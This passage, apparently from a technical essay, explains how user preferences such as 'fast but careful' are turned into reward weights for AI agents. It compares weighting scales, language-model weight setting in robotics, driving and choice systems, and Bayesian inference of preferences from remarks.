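"Moderately more important" thus gives care a weight of 0.75. But the word "moderately" doesn't imply a ratio of 3, and other researchers have proposed different conversions. In the formulas below, x is the word's position on the scale from 1 to 9, and the times are how much time one fewer error is worth among plans A to E.

| Scale | Formula for the ratio | "Moderately" (x = 3) | "Strongly" (x = 5) |
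|---|---|---|---|
| Saaty's | x | 2 min 27 s | 4 min 5 s |
| Power | x² | 7 min 21 s | 20 min 24 s |
| Square root | √x | 1 min 25 s | 1 min 50 s |
| Geometric | (√2)^(x − 1) | 1 min 38 s | 3 min 16 s |
| Logarithmic | log₂(x + 1) | 1 min 38 s | 2 min 7 s |
| Balanced | p ÷ (1 − p), where p = 0.45 + 0.05x | 1 min 13 s | 1 min 54 s |

The same word can make an error count six or more times as much on one scale as on another. For both words, an agent using the power scale chooses plan E, while an agent using any of the other scales chooses D.

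The whole numbers on Saaty's scale produce unevenly spaced weights. Moving from 1 to 2 raises the weight on care from 0.5 to 0.67, but moving from 8 to 9 raises it only from 0.89 to 0.90. Salo and Hämäläinen's balanced scale instead starts from evenly spaced weights (0.5, 0.55, 0.6 and so on up to 0.9) and calculates the ratios from them. However, even spacing doesn't establish what people mean by "moderately".

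Pöyhönen, Hämäläinen and Salo (1997) studied the question in *An Experiment on the Numerical Modelling of Verbal Ratio Statements* because they thought there was too little empirical evidence to choose among the scales. Experiments give the balanced scale some support. People's comparisons contradict one another less with it than with the whole numbers, and their weights vary less. But a user can use "strongly" consistently and still mean a ratio of 2 where the agent assumes 5, so consistency is a limited test.

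The wording of Saaty's scale also mixes how sure someone is with how large the difference is. In the standard definitions, "very strong" importance means that an activity's dominance "is demonstrated in practice", and "extreme" importance means that the evidence for it is as strong as possible. A user who is completely certain that care matters a little more than speed could reasonably pick 9, and the agent would then run plan E and make her wait an hour and a half. The question "how much more important?" also doesn't mention a range, so the answer has the same problems that arose with plan F.

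MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique) also starts from words, but the words describe differences in value between options. It needs only these qualitative judgements, according to *On the mathematical foundations of MACBETH* (Bana e Costa, de Corte and Vansnick, 2004). The user places each difference in one of six categories, numbered here from 1 to 6: very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong and extreme. Roszkowska describes the procedure as filling a matrix with these judgements, revising them if they aren't consistent enough, and then calculating the scores.

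On the database, the user compares E, A and the imaginary plan with 90 minutes and 100 errors. Suppose she finds E weakly better than A, A moderately better than the imaginary plan, and E very strongly better than it. The scores v come from a linear programme, a standard method for finding the smallest or largest value that satisfies a set of inequalities:

minimise v(E), with v(imaginary plan) = 0, subject to

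- v(x) − v(y) ≥ k, if the difference between x and y is in category k
- [v(x) − v(y)] − [v(u) − v(z)] ≥ k − m, if the second difference is in a weaker category m

The smallest solution is v(A) = 3 and v(E) = 5. This gives weights of 3/8 on time and 5/8 on errors, the same as in the swing-weighting example, so the agent runs D.

Those weights look more exact than her answers were. She established only that E beats A by less than A beats the imaginary plan. Any ratio between 1 and 2 fits that, so an error could be worth anywhere from 49 seconds to 1 minute 38 seconds. D is the best choice over most of this range, but B is the best at the bottom of it. An agent using MACBETH should check the whole range before it treats the calculated weights as hers.

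The least demanding methods need only the ranking. Rank-order centroid weights average all the sets of weights that agree with it:

weight of the objective ranked i-th out of n = (1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For "care first, speed second", the weight on care could be anything from 0.5 to 1. Averaging over that range gives care 0.75 and speed 0.25. Another common formula, rank-sum weighting, gives each objective points in reverse order of rank and divides by the total. Here care gets two points and speed gets one, so the weight on care is 0.67.

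| Method | What the user supplies | Weight on errors | One error fewer is worth | Plan from A to E | Plan if F joins and the weights stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 100 points and 60 points | 0.625 | 1 min 22 s | D | D |
| MACBETH | three verbal differences | 0.625 | 1 min 22 s | D | D |
| Rank-sum | the ranking | 0.67 | 1 min 38 s | D | E |
| Rank-order centroid | the ranking | 0.75 | 2 min 27 s | D | E |
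| Saaty's scale | "moderately" | 0.75 | 2 min 27 s | D | E |
| Saaty's scale | "extremely" | 0.9 | 7 min 21 s | E | E |

Most of the methods choose D, mainly because it is the best plan across a wide range of weights, so even a fairly large error in the weight can leave the choice unchanged. If every weight on care between 0.5 and 1 were equally likely, D would be the best plan for 71 per cent of them, E for 22 per cent and B for 7 per cent. With a longer list of plans, the methods would probably disagree more often.

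With centroid weights, adding an objective also changes the ratio between the existing weights, even if the user has said nothing new about those objectives. If she adds a third objective at the bottom of her ranking, say the cost of computing, the weights become 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Care is now weighted 2.2 times as heavily as speed instead of three times, and the value of an error falls from 2 minutes 27 seconds to 1 minute 48 seconds.

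In *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) ran an internet experiment in which each participant applied five methods to options that the participants had thought up themselves. The methods included swing weighting, trade-offs and a version of Saaty's method. According to Monat, none of the methods was clearly best. An agent still has a reason to prefer swing weighting or MACBETH, at least in the form used above, because the user's answers then refer to stated amounts of time and errors, unlike a ranking or a bare "moderately".

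### A weight is not a share of the outcome

Even when the ranges are fixed and the user has thought hard about her weights, she may wrongly expect a fifty-fifty split to make both objectives do about equally well. With equal weights on A to E, the agent runs B, which achieves 88 per cent of the possible saving in time and 61 per cent of the possible reduction in errors. Plan C is much closer to even, at 75 and 67 per cent, but it lies in a dent in the frontier, so no weights would make the agent choose it.

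Engineers face the same problem when they train a model to do several tasks at once. Jiang, Sunder and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Aware Pareto Steering for Multi-Task Speech LLMs*, worked with a speech model that transcribes recordings, marks when each word ends, and translates. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses, numbers that measure how badly the model does each task. If someone asks for priorities of 0.4 on transcription, 0.4 on timing and 0.2 on translation, using those numbers directly as the weights doesn't generally produce the compromise they asked for.

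Jiang and colleagues first had to define what a request means as an outcome. They trained three specialist models, each with 0.98 of the weight on one task, and measured how far the shared model's losses were from each specialist's. The higher a task's priority p, the smaller its share of the total distance should be:

target share = (1 − p) ÷ (number of tasks − 1)

The request above therefore has target shares of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Training starts with the requested priorities as weights. At the start of each later round, the method compares the actual shares with the targets and corrects the weights:

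new weight ∝ old weight × (actual share ÷ target share)

If the model is too far from the timing specialist, the weight on timing goes up. Over eight rounds of 10,000 training steps, the shares moved towards their targets and the weights moved far from 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Across six different requests, the average mismatch between actual and target shares was 0.091, versus 0.240 with fixed weights.

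That improvement is partly built in, since the method corrects the mismatch that the score measures. The results on recordings kept out of training are more mixed. Timing error fell for all six requests, from an average of 46.6 milliseconds to 39.2. Transcription got slightly worse for all six, and translation improved for three. With a transcription priority of 0.6, the model got 7.21 per cent of words wrong, against 7.14 per cent with plain fixed weights. Each figure comes from a single training run. A user who cares mainly about transcription might well prefer the fixed-weight model, even though it matched her request less closely.

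The fixed weights weren't easy to interpret either. Tripling the weight on transcription from 0.2 to 0.6, with the rest divided equally between the other two tasks, cut the word error rate only from 7.31 to 7.14 per cent.

Correcting the weights also works only if some set of weights produces the requested outcome. Jiang and colleagues assume this in their proof, and their six requests were consistent with it. For the database, however, no set of weights produces plan C's nearly even split.

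## Systems that translate sentences into reward weights

Most systems that act on requests like "fast but careful" work in two steps. Engineers first train an agent that can behave sensibly under many sets of reward weights. A language model then turns the user's sentence into one of those sets, and the agent acts on it without further training.

What the engineers train is a policy, the rule by which an agent picks its next action. They could train one policy for each set of weights, but *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026), which deals with language models, points out that N preferences would then take N training runs and N copies of the model. The standard alternative gives the weights to a single policy as an extra input and trains it to do well on average over weights drawn at random:

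maximise the average over w of w₁ × (reward on objective 1) + … + w_K × (reward on objective K)

*Promptable Behaviors* (Hwang, Weihs and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a household robot that searches simulated houses for an object such as an apple. Before each training search, the system draws five weights that sum to 1, for time efficiency, path efficiency, exploring the house, inspecting objects and safety. The robot receives these weights along with its camera image, and its reward is the weighted sum of its scores on these five objectives.

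After training, changing the weights changes the robot's behaviour. When exploring the house gets four times the weight of each other objective, the exploration score rises from 0.34 to about 1. Extra weight on safety raises the safety score from 0.77 to 0.83, but the robot then finds the object in 50 per cent of searches, down from 60 per cent with equal weights. Its searches end after 52 steps on average, the same as when time has the extra weight. The scoring may partly explain this, because the safety objective deducts points for steps spent near places the robot can't reach, so ending a search early is one way to lose fewer. Hwang and colleagues left success out of the objectives because users expect it by default, but the success rate evidently changes with the weights.

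### Five numbers from one sentence

Hwang and colleagues gave ChatGPT an instruction and the definitions of the objectives, and asked it for five weights. Some prompts also included six example instructions with answers from human experts, asked for step-by-step reasoning, or did both. The researchers also tried two ways of finding the weights without language. In one, the user steers the robot through a single search, and the system looks for the weights under which the trained policy would be most likely to make the same moves. In the other, the user compares pairs of searches, or pairs of groups of searches, and says which she prefers.

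| Input | Similarity to expert weights | Human win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence, plain ChatGPT | 0.53 | not measured |
| Sentence, with six examples | 0.53 | not measured |
| Sentence, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Sentence, with both | 0.48 | not measured |
| One demonstration | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 50 comparisons of single searches | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| 10 comparisons of groups of five | 0.86 | 0.59 |
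| 25 comparisons of groups of two | 0.94 | 0.65 |

The first column of numbers is cosine similarity, which treats two lists of weights as arrows and measures how nearly they point the same way:

similarity = (w · v) ÷ (length of w × length of v)

Scores run from 0, for weights with no objective in common, to 1, for identical weights. Equal weights, which ignore the instruction, score between 0.66 and 0.78 against the six example answers, so 0.61 may be a poor result. In one example, a child is asleep and the answer puts 0.6 on one objective and 0.1 on each of the others, and equal weights have a similarity of 0.71 to that answer. If the expert weights in the test were distributed similarly, equal weights would have scored higher than ChatGPT and at least as high as the single demonstration.

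The prompt may explain some of this. It lists safety as the fourth objective, but the examples about the sleeping child and expensive furniture put the 0.6 meant for safety in the fifth position, which the list assigns to inspecting objects. A model that follows the list will therefore answer the same request differently from one that follows the examples. This could be why the examples didn't help, though Hwang and colleagues don't test it. The prompt also calls for "spiked" weights, with the most important objective far above the least important. The results describe ChatGPT in 2023 under that prompt, and they are a poor guide to what current models can do.

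The methods rank somewhat differently by win rate. People read a scenario, such as being late for a meeting, and watched two searches, one run with the weights predicted for that scenario and the other with weights predicted for a different one. The win rate is how often they preferred the matching search, so guessing would give 0.50. Language came second at 0.60, ahead of the demonstration, although its weights were further from the experts'. The 50 single comparisons produced weights with a similarity of only 0.36 but almost exactly matched the demonstration's win rate. The best method, at 0.65, required the user to watch 100 searches rather than write one sentence.

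The similarity between two sets of weights doesn't reliably show whether they lead to the same behaviour, because a weight matters only if changing it changes what the agent does. On the database, sets of weights with 0.46 and 0.48 on time have a similarity of 0.999, but the first selects plan D and the second plan B. Sets with 0.48 and 0.82 on time have a similarity of only 0.82, yet both select B. The win rate is closer to what a user cares about, but it is an easy test, because a search could beat one meant for a different scenario and still be far from the best available.

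### Weights that depend on the room

Hwang and colleagues assume that a user's preference stays the same over time, but someone who wants a robot to keep its distance in a crowded kitchen may not mind it passing close by in an empty corridor. Sethuraman and colleagues' robot-navigation system therefore stores a readable rule first and works out the weights later. One model describes the camera image, including the type of room, the lighting, the objects and whether anyone is present. A second model uses the user's remark to add a rule tied to those conditions, or to change or delete an older rule. A third uses the scene and the relevant rules to set four weights between 0 and 1, for efficiency, distance from obstacles, distance from people, and velocity. No rule may override the baseline requirements of reaching the goal and avoiding collisions.

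The researchers tested the parts separately. On 70 indoor photographs, the model they chose for describing scenes, Gemini 2.0 Flash, named the room correctly 98.6 per cent of the time but recognised only 53.6 per cent of the objects. The system can't apply a rule about fragile bottles if this model misses the bottles. To test the last step, the researchers wrote target weights for 27 scenes by hand, using only 0, 0.5 and 1. Mistral Large 2.1 was off by 0.10 on average, GPT-4o by 0.14, GPT-4o mini by 0.19 and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 0.44. Answering 0.5 every time would be off by at most 0.5, so Gemini's weights were close to useless here. Mistral's were accurate enough to tell low, medium and high apart, which is all these targets can test.

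In the user study, 24 people looked at pictures of rooms, said how they would like a robot to behave there, and rated the rules that GPT-4o and Mistral derived from their remarks. On a seven-point scale, the rules' interpretability averaged 6.08 for GPT-4o and 6.35 for Mistral. No robot acted on the resulting weights during the study, so participants could confirm that a rule captured what they had said, but not that they liked the trade-off it led to. For example, a rule to keep away from people in the kitchen can be clear without specifying how much longer the trip may take.

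Separate trials on a real robot give some idea of the price. In a home kitchen, a preference for keeping away from people raised the average distance from 1.42 to 2.01 metres, and the average speed fell from 0.24 to 0.09 metres per second. A preference for efficiency shortened the path from 3.26 to 2.96 metres, but here too the speed fell to 0.09. At those averages the "efficient" trip took about 33 seconds and the ordinary one about 14. The system defines efficiency as a short path, and by that measure it succeeded. A user in a hurry would disagree. (The three models also need about 19 seconds between them to process a new remark, so on a trip this short the robot could arrive before its new weights do.)

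A self-driving system by Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, deals with speed more directly. When a passenger says "Please be quick", the language model can change two things: the speed the car aims for, and how strongly the planner penalises departures from it. The first is a standard and the second a weight. The model sets six weights as whole numbers, which the system divides by their average:

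weight used = (expert's scale for that term) × (model's number ÷ average of the six numbers)

If all six weights start at 5 and the model raises speed to 10, speed counts twice as much as before relative to everything else, including the risk of a collision. A passenger who asks for a quick ride probably hasn't agreed to that. To limit the danger, the designers add a very large penalty, which the language model can't change, to any path whose estimated chance of collision passes a threshold.

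### A weighted sum against a tournament

When the options are already on a list, a language model can choose one directly, without setting weights. In *LISTEN to Your Preferences*, Jovine, Ye and colleagues (2025) compared both approaches on flights, headphones and university exam timetables. For each choice, someone with experience of the task described what they wanted and ranked between 11 and 16 of the options. A method did well if its pick came high in that ranking.

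The first method, LISTEN-U, refines a linear utility (a weighted sum). The language model proposes weights for the numerical attributes, which are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a program finds the option with the highest score. The model then reviews that option with its real price and times, along with details the score leaves out, such as a product description. It criticises the choice, revises the weights and repeats the process. Seeing real values helps, but what a weight means still depends on the range of each attribute.

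LISTEN-T runs a tournament. In each of 24 rounds, the model picks the best option from a random batch, and then it chooses among the winners. This method could select plan C for the database user, which LISTEN-U could never do, but it produces no weights that a user could inspect or reuse on next month's list.

The researchers devised a measure called concordance to predict which method will do better. They draw 10,000 random sets of weights, each weight between −1 and 1, and count how often the top-scoring option is one the expert ranked. The last column below gives the chance that an option picked at random is one the expert ranked.

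| Choice | Options | Ranked by the expert | Concordance | Blind pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.0015 | 0.002 |
| Flights, Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.0025 | 0.018 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.055 | 0.195 |
| Flights, Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.336 | 0.056 |

LISTEN-U did best where concordance was high, and LISTEN-T was steadier across problems. Both generally did better than asking the model to rank the whole list at once. The wording of the requests explains much of this, because some requests set limits or strict priorities, which a weighted sum handles badly. The Chicago traveller will pay at most $400 a ticket and refuses to leave before 12:30 on the Friday. The exam request puts its aims in tiers, and the lower tiers only break ties in the higher ones.

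Jovine and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting the headphones request without its hard requirements. Concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244, LISTEN-U improved markedly, and LISTEN-T stayed about the same. The result fits the explanation, but some of the improvement may come from other changes in the rewrite. In the strict version, the user asks for a Sennheiser model and prefers the cheaper of two equally good pairs, while in the softer one the user says that price doesn't matter.

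Sensible weights might also still work when the concordance is low. Random weights between −1 and 1 are as likely to favour a higher price as a lower one, and in three of the four cases they did worse than a blind pick. The exam request defines eleven attributes, so fewer than one random draw in 2,000 has the right sign on all of them. In the database example, an expert who ranked only plan D would get a concordance of about 0.09, although a sensible weighted sum easily finds D. If she ranked only plan C, the concordance would be zero. Both scores are near the bottom of the scale, but the weighted sum is at fault only for C.

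The tournament can also miss good options, because it chooses only from those that appear in its batches. With 24 batches of 32, any given exam timetable has only about a 14 per cent chance of appearing, compared with 98 per cent for an Ithaca flight. At least one of the expert's eleven timetables usually appears, so the exam tournament can still do fairly well, but it will miss the best one most of the time.

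To test how much of the success comes from the user's words, the researchers removed the description of what the user wanted and left only the model's role and the definitions of the attributes. Llama 3.3 then did worse in the tournament on all four problems. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model, the removal made no clear difference in most settings. The model apparently picked reasonable flights using general information about what people want. That may satisfy a typical user, but it doesn't translate what a particular user wrote, and it will fail anyone who wants something unusual.

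### A weight hidden in a bonus

*VORTEX* (Xiong and Tambe, 2026) presents a system for organisations that already have a carefully designed reward and want to adjust it with a remark. The system never asks for or states a weight. In the main test, a simulated health programme can call up to 400 of 800 mothers in each round, and the existing reward measures how much good the calls do. An official adds that the programme should slightly prefer mothers on low incomes. A language model writes a bonus for calling such mothers, and an existing optimiser plans the calls using the old reward plus the bonus. The system then adds a written comparison of the outcome with the previous round to the prompt, and the model writes a new bonus.

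As in CUPID, the size of the bonus acts as a weight. Let λ be the weight on the original reward and 1 − λ the weight on the official's preference. Xiong and Tambe show that the matching bonus is proportional to (1 − λ) ÷ λ, so lowering λ from 0.8 to 0.5 multiplies the bonus by four. The system sets λ without showing the official its value.

The paper proves that the process converges to a point on the Pareto frontier, under several assumptions. The optimiser must find the best plan for any reward it receives, and the measure of how far the plan departs from the preference must be convex. The verbal feedback must point in the right direction on average, or nearly so, which is a strong assumption when a language model is commenting on its own last attempt. Finally, the model's interpretation of the preference must correspond to some value of λ.

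The phrase "some value" is the weak point of this guarantee for a user. In the database example, an agent could run plans A, B, D or E and still satisfy the theorem. Xiong and Tambe show two runs that start from the same plan and settle at different points, one with more utility and the other closer to the stated preference. They present this as a way to serve different stakeholders, who can steer the next run with further remarks. The proof also relies on a theorem that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. That is false for plan C, though it can hold where a planner can mix policies.

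In the test, a request worded as a slight preference for low-income mothers produced a large shift in who received calls. These mothers are half the simulated population. The original plan gave them 22 per cent of the calls, and the plan with the bonus gave them 75 per cent, so the new plan over-represented them by almost as much as the original had under-represented them. VORTEX kept more of the original benefit than an earlier system in which the language model rewrites the whole reward. The earlier system's results varied widely over five rounds, and its utility collapsed at one point.

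### Fixed objectives, weighted sums and one right answer

| System | What the language model produces | Where the objectives come from | Weighted sum | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | five weights | designers | yes | experts' weights |
| Sethuraman and colleagues | rules, then four weights | designers | yes | hand-written weights for each scene |
| Jovine and colleagues, LISTEN-U | weights, revised repeatedly | columns in the data | yes | one expert's ranking |
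| Jovine and colleagues, LISTEN-T | a choice | anything in the description | no | one expert's ranking |
| Xiong and Tambe | a bonus | existing reward plus the remark | yes, unstated | any point on the frontier |

A fixed set of objectives is the hardest limit to overcome by choosing better weights. No pair of weights on minutes and errors will make the database agent take a backup. Requests about the order of the work cause a similar problem. In *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) study instructions such as delivering all supplies of one type before starting on another. An ordinary reward depends on the current state and action, which may not show what the agent delivered last. The database user might likewise want all the duplicates merged before any street names change.

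Their solution has the language model write two rewards as code. One scores the choice of the next subtask, given the previous one, and the other scores the individual actions within a subtask. In a simulated rescue task, 77 per cent of the policies that completed the job followed the delivery instruction perfectly, compared with 12.5 per cent with an ordinary reward. Human viewers rated how well the agents followed it at 4.76 and 2.42 out of 5, respectively. In a kitchen task, an ordinary reward could have expressed the required order of chopping vegetables, but the code was so awkward that only one of the candidates got it right. In principle, an ordinary reward could also express the rescue instruction if the state recorded the last subtask. Still, the kitchen result suggests that language models do better when the reward is organised the way people describe the job.

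Plan C makes the case against linearity look stronger than it is. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), a study of donor heart allocation, fitted weighted sums to people's choices between policies. Language models that could also read the participants' explanations predicted the choices no better. A weighted sum may therefore describe many people's preferences fairly well but still fail on requests that include a firm limit.

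One remedy is to have the user set the limit instead of the language model. *LAPPI* (Kuroki, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a trip planner in which the user types the total time available, because people usually know that number. The model scores each sight for how well it suits the user and estimates how long to stay there. The designers fixed the weights at 1.0 for the scores and 0.1 for time. If a traveller wants to see as much as possible, even briefly, the visits get shorter but the weights stay the same. Twelve participants found planning easier and more efficient with this system than with ordinary tools, which included Google Maps and ChatGPT.

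The remaining assumption, that each sentence has one correct set of weights, is plainly too strong for the database, since many different weights select plan D. Jiang and colleagues, whose speech model adjusts its weights to match a requested balance, must assume a particular mathematical shape to guarantee that only one set of weights fits. Evidence also suggests that one sentence can stand for several preferences. Jovine and colleagues gave four other people the experts' written requests and asked them to choose. Some chose very well by the expert's ranking, but many of the top choices weren't in the ranking at all. Four people are too few to measure how widely preferences vary, but a system that scores badly against one writer's ranking may have found what another person writing the same sentence would have wanted.

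An agent can instead keep every set of weights that fits what it knows. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) does this to evaluate language models' answers. Each comparison a person makes rules out some weights, and the method gives a verdict only if every remaining set of weights produces the same one. If the database user prefers D to B and D to E, every remaining set selects D, so the agent doesn't need to know which set is hers. If she prefers C to both B and D, no weights remain, so the agent learns that she isn't using a weighted sum of these two objectives.

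If the agent must act while the remaining weights still lead to different plans, it can choose the plan whose worst score across those weights is best. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) applies this rule to hospital planning with weights from language models. This choice differed from the choice under average weights in 10 of 16 comparisons for outpatient scheduling and 5 of 6 for emergency departments. The rule doesn't protect against weights outside the set, and the paper warns that agreement among the models doesn't make their weights reliable.

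In the database example, suppose the agent knows only that the time weight lies between 0.3 and 0.7. Over that range, the worst score is 0.309 for plan B, 0.304 for C and 0.368 for D, where lower is better. The cautious rule selects C because its worst score is the lowest, even though C is not the best plan under any single set of weights.

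## Inferring a preference from why something was said

Most of these systems look for the weights that a sentence expresses. Another approach treats the sentence as evidence. The user said it for a reason, and the agent works out which preferences would have given her that reason. It starts with a probability for every set of weights w that it considers possible, and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule:

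P(w | remark, situation) ∝ P(remark | w, situation) × P(w)

The first factor on the right models the speaker by giving the probability that a user with weights w would make this remark in this situation. Because that probability depends on the situation, the same words can support different weights on different occasions. Lassiter and Goodman's model of "fast" works the same way, except that the listener infers a standard for what counts as fast instead of a set of weights.

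### "Be quick", before plan E and before plan B

Suppose the agent announces the plan that its default settings select, with its time and number of errors, and the user replies "be quick". For simplicity, assume she would spend up to 5 seconds, 30 seconds, 2 minutes or 10 minutes to avoid an error, with equal probability. The best plans for these four values are A, B, D and E, respectively.

The agent also needs a speaker model. A simple one assumes that she expects her remark to move the agent to the next quicker plan, and that she is more likely to speak the more she would gain:

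gain = minutes saved − v × errors added

P("be quick" | v) = 1 / (1 + exp(−gain / 10))

Here v is the number of minutes that avoiding one error is worth. A user with nothing to gain or lose by speaking does so half the time, and the 10 sets how consistently she follows her own interest. Moving from E to D saves 40 minutes and adds 6 errors, while moving from B to A saves 10 minutes and adds 60 errors.

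| One error fewer is worth | Chance of "be quick" before E | Probability after the remark | Chance of "be quick" before B | Probability after the remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 98% | 32% | 62% | 84% |
| 30 seconds | 98% | 32% | 12% | 16% |
| 2 minutes | 94% | 31% | under 0.01% | 0% |
| 10 minutes | 12% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

If the agent is about to run plan E, nearly everyone would want it to hurry up, so the remark makes only the most patient user unlikely. If it is about to run plan B, the remark points strongly to someone who hardly minds errors. The agent can then choose the plan with the lowest expected loss, which depends on the average value of an error. After the remark about E, that average is 1 minute 12 seconds, so the agent runs D. After the remark about B, it is 9 seconds, just below the 10 seconds at which A stops being the best plan, so the agent runs A.

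The second result also depends heavily on the starting probabilities. If the agent had begun with 5, 45, 40 and 10 per cent for the four values, the average after the remark would be 21 seconds and the agent would stick with B, apparently ignoring what she said. But on those assumptions, it had only about an 8 per cent chance of hearing "be quick" before plan B. An agent that hears something so unexpected should consider whether its speaker model is wrong.

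A robot-learning method from MIT also interprets a remark relative to what the agent is already doing. In Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, a person nudges a robot or a simulated car while telling it what to change. One language model picks out the objectives that the remark concerns. Another proposes a shift μ in each weight, along with its confidence in that shift. The update for each weight is:

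new weight = old weight + (σ² × effect of the nudge + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

The variance σ² is small when the model's confidence is high, so a clear remark counts for more than the nudge and a vague one counts for less. The term Λ is large for any objective the remark doesn't concern, which keeps that objective's weight close to its old value.

In simulated driving with remarks that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone", combining words with nudges gave much better estimates of the weights than nudges alone. On a road with a cone and a puddle, the error was 0.076 with both and 0.594 with nudges alone. Leaving out the nudge's separate contribution to the update made little difference in these tests, but the combined method was clearly more accurate with 15 non-experts, who said things like "move to the right lane", which matches none of the objectives directly. The database user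 can't nudge the agent, but picking a different plan from the list would serve a similar purpose.

### Words that select an option and describe a preference

The words a user chooses to identify an option may also reveal why she wants it. Lin, Fried and colleagues (2022), in *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, give the example of a traveller who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight" when that flight happens to be expensive. Because she called it the JetBlue flight and not the expensive one, the airline probably matters more to her than the price, and she may still prefer a cheap flight when everything else is equal. An agent that considered only which flight she chose might instead conclude that she likes expensive flights.

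Their speaker model mixes two reasons for choosing words:

P(remark | w, options) = α × P_action + (1 − α) × P_reward

P_action is the chance that she would use these words to get the agent to pick the right flight now. It depends on which flight is best under w and how well the remark identifies that flight among the ones on offer. P_reward is the chance that she would use the words to describe her preferences, whatever flights are available. The researchers set α, which measures how short-sighted she is, at 0.5.

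FLIGHTPREF, a game built to test the model, has two players, a user and an assistant. The user receives a hidden list of eight weights on things like price, airline and number of stops, each set at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. In the first of six rounds, both players see three flights and the user describes the one she wants. In each later round, the assistant either guesses her favourite among three new flights or asks for another description. Correct guesses earn points, with more for guessing without asking for another description, and wrong guesses lose points, so the user has a reason to say things that will still be useful in later rounds. Paid online workers played 813 games and produced 2,568 remarks, ranging from "jetblue one" to long lists of likes and dislikes, and even the long lists left the trade-offs between features ambiguous.

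The researchers kept 91 games for testing. After each remark, the model used its estimated weights to choose one flight from each of 1,000 new sets of three, and the researchers counted how often it picked the flight that the true weights favoured. Guessing at random would be right a third of the time.

| What the model uses | Correct choices among new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight the words refer to (α = 1) | 52.8% |
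| Only the words as a description (α = 0) | 57.8% |
| Both (α = 0.5) | 59.1% |
| Exact values of two weights, nothing about the rest | 51.5% |
| Exact values of three weights, nothing about the rest | 60.2% |

Using both sources clearly improves on the first method, which represents earlier work, but scores only 1.3 points higher than reading the words as a description alone. This advantage grew as the game went on, because users kept mentioning the same strong preferences while each new choice revealed something about the other features. A hypothetical model that always used the better of the two readings in each round reached 62.9 per cent. A fixed α therefore performs less well than it could, since some remarks are mostly about the flight at hand and others mostly about the person.

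These early figures come from small language models and may overstate the models' performance, because the test used the 91 games in which the players had communicated best. The users were also acting out preferences the researchers had assigned to them.

The later paper *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) keeps the flights but drops the remarks, so the assistant sees only which of three flights a simulated user picks in each of five rounds. An exact Bayesian program starts with 624 possible users and updates their probabilities after every choice. By the end, it predicts new choices correctly 81 per cent of the time. None of the eight language models tested, all from 2024 or 2025, got above 58 per cent, and most hardly improved after the first round. Three of the smaller models reached 68 to 76 per cent after being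 trained to imitate the program, including its wrong guesses. They reached only 53 to 62 per cent when trained on the user's actual choices, presumably because the right answers don't show how uncertain an assistant should be at each point.

In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined the internal states of the trained models to check whether they held probabilities about the user or only imitated the program's answers. The model trained on the program's guesses agreed with the program 84 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent for the model trained on correct answers. The researchers could read probabilities for the user's preferences from the middle layers of both models, more accurately from the first. Copying these beliefs from the first model into the second raised the second's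 agreement with the program, but not to the first's level. The first model therefore seems both to have better beliefs and to use them better.

Neither study shows how well current models would handle Lin and colleagues' ambiguous remarks. People's choices may often be better evidence of their preferences than what they say. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) gave one AI agent a person's written instructions and another the same person's choices. About half the people conveyed their preferences better through choices and a quarter through instructions, with no difference for the rest.

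### Instructions and descriptions

A user can tell an agent what to do ("Run plan B") or what they want ("I'd wait half a minute to avoid an error"). *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) calls the first kind of remark an instruction and the second a description. The instruction works perfectly while plan B is available but is no direct help once it isn't. The description still applies to next month's plans, though it may not settle today's choice.

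Which kind a sensible speaker prefers depends on how many choices the listener will make on the strength of the remark. Sumers and colleagues call this number the horizon, H:

value of a remark = (1/H) × reward from the present choice + (1 − 1/H) × average reward from future choices

When H is 1, only the present choice counts, and instructions work best. As H grows, descriptions become more effective than instructions. So if the user gives an instruction, the agent can infer that she was probably thinking about the case in front of her, and it shouldn't generalise much from what she said.

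Sumers and colleagues tested the idea with 99 people who played guides to mushroom-picking tourists. The guides could see the first patch each tourist would visit, and knew whether zero, one or three unknown patches would follow. They mostly gave instructions when there was only one patch and descriptions when there were more. The researchers fed the 2,772 remarks to several simulated listeners. One that took the remarks literally earned an average reward of 0.79 in future patches. One that inferred both the number of patches and the preferences earned 0.94. This was slightly more than a listener given the true number of patches earned, because the guides didn't follow the theory exactly.

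Generalising too much from an instruction can be worse than not generalising at all. In simulations from *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022), some speakers cared only about the present patch, and a listener that assumed they were thinking further ahead did worse than the literal listener. The database agent runs the same risk if the user says "be quick" because she has a meeting in half an hour. The same words in her settings for a monthly job would be better evidence of a lasting preference.

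### A stated number is evidence too

The user might go further and enter an exchange rate of one minute per error. She chose that number with particular plans in mind, so it may not be final. Among plans A to E, any rate between 56 seconds and 6 minutes 40 seconds per error selects D, so she had no reason to be more exact.

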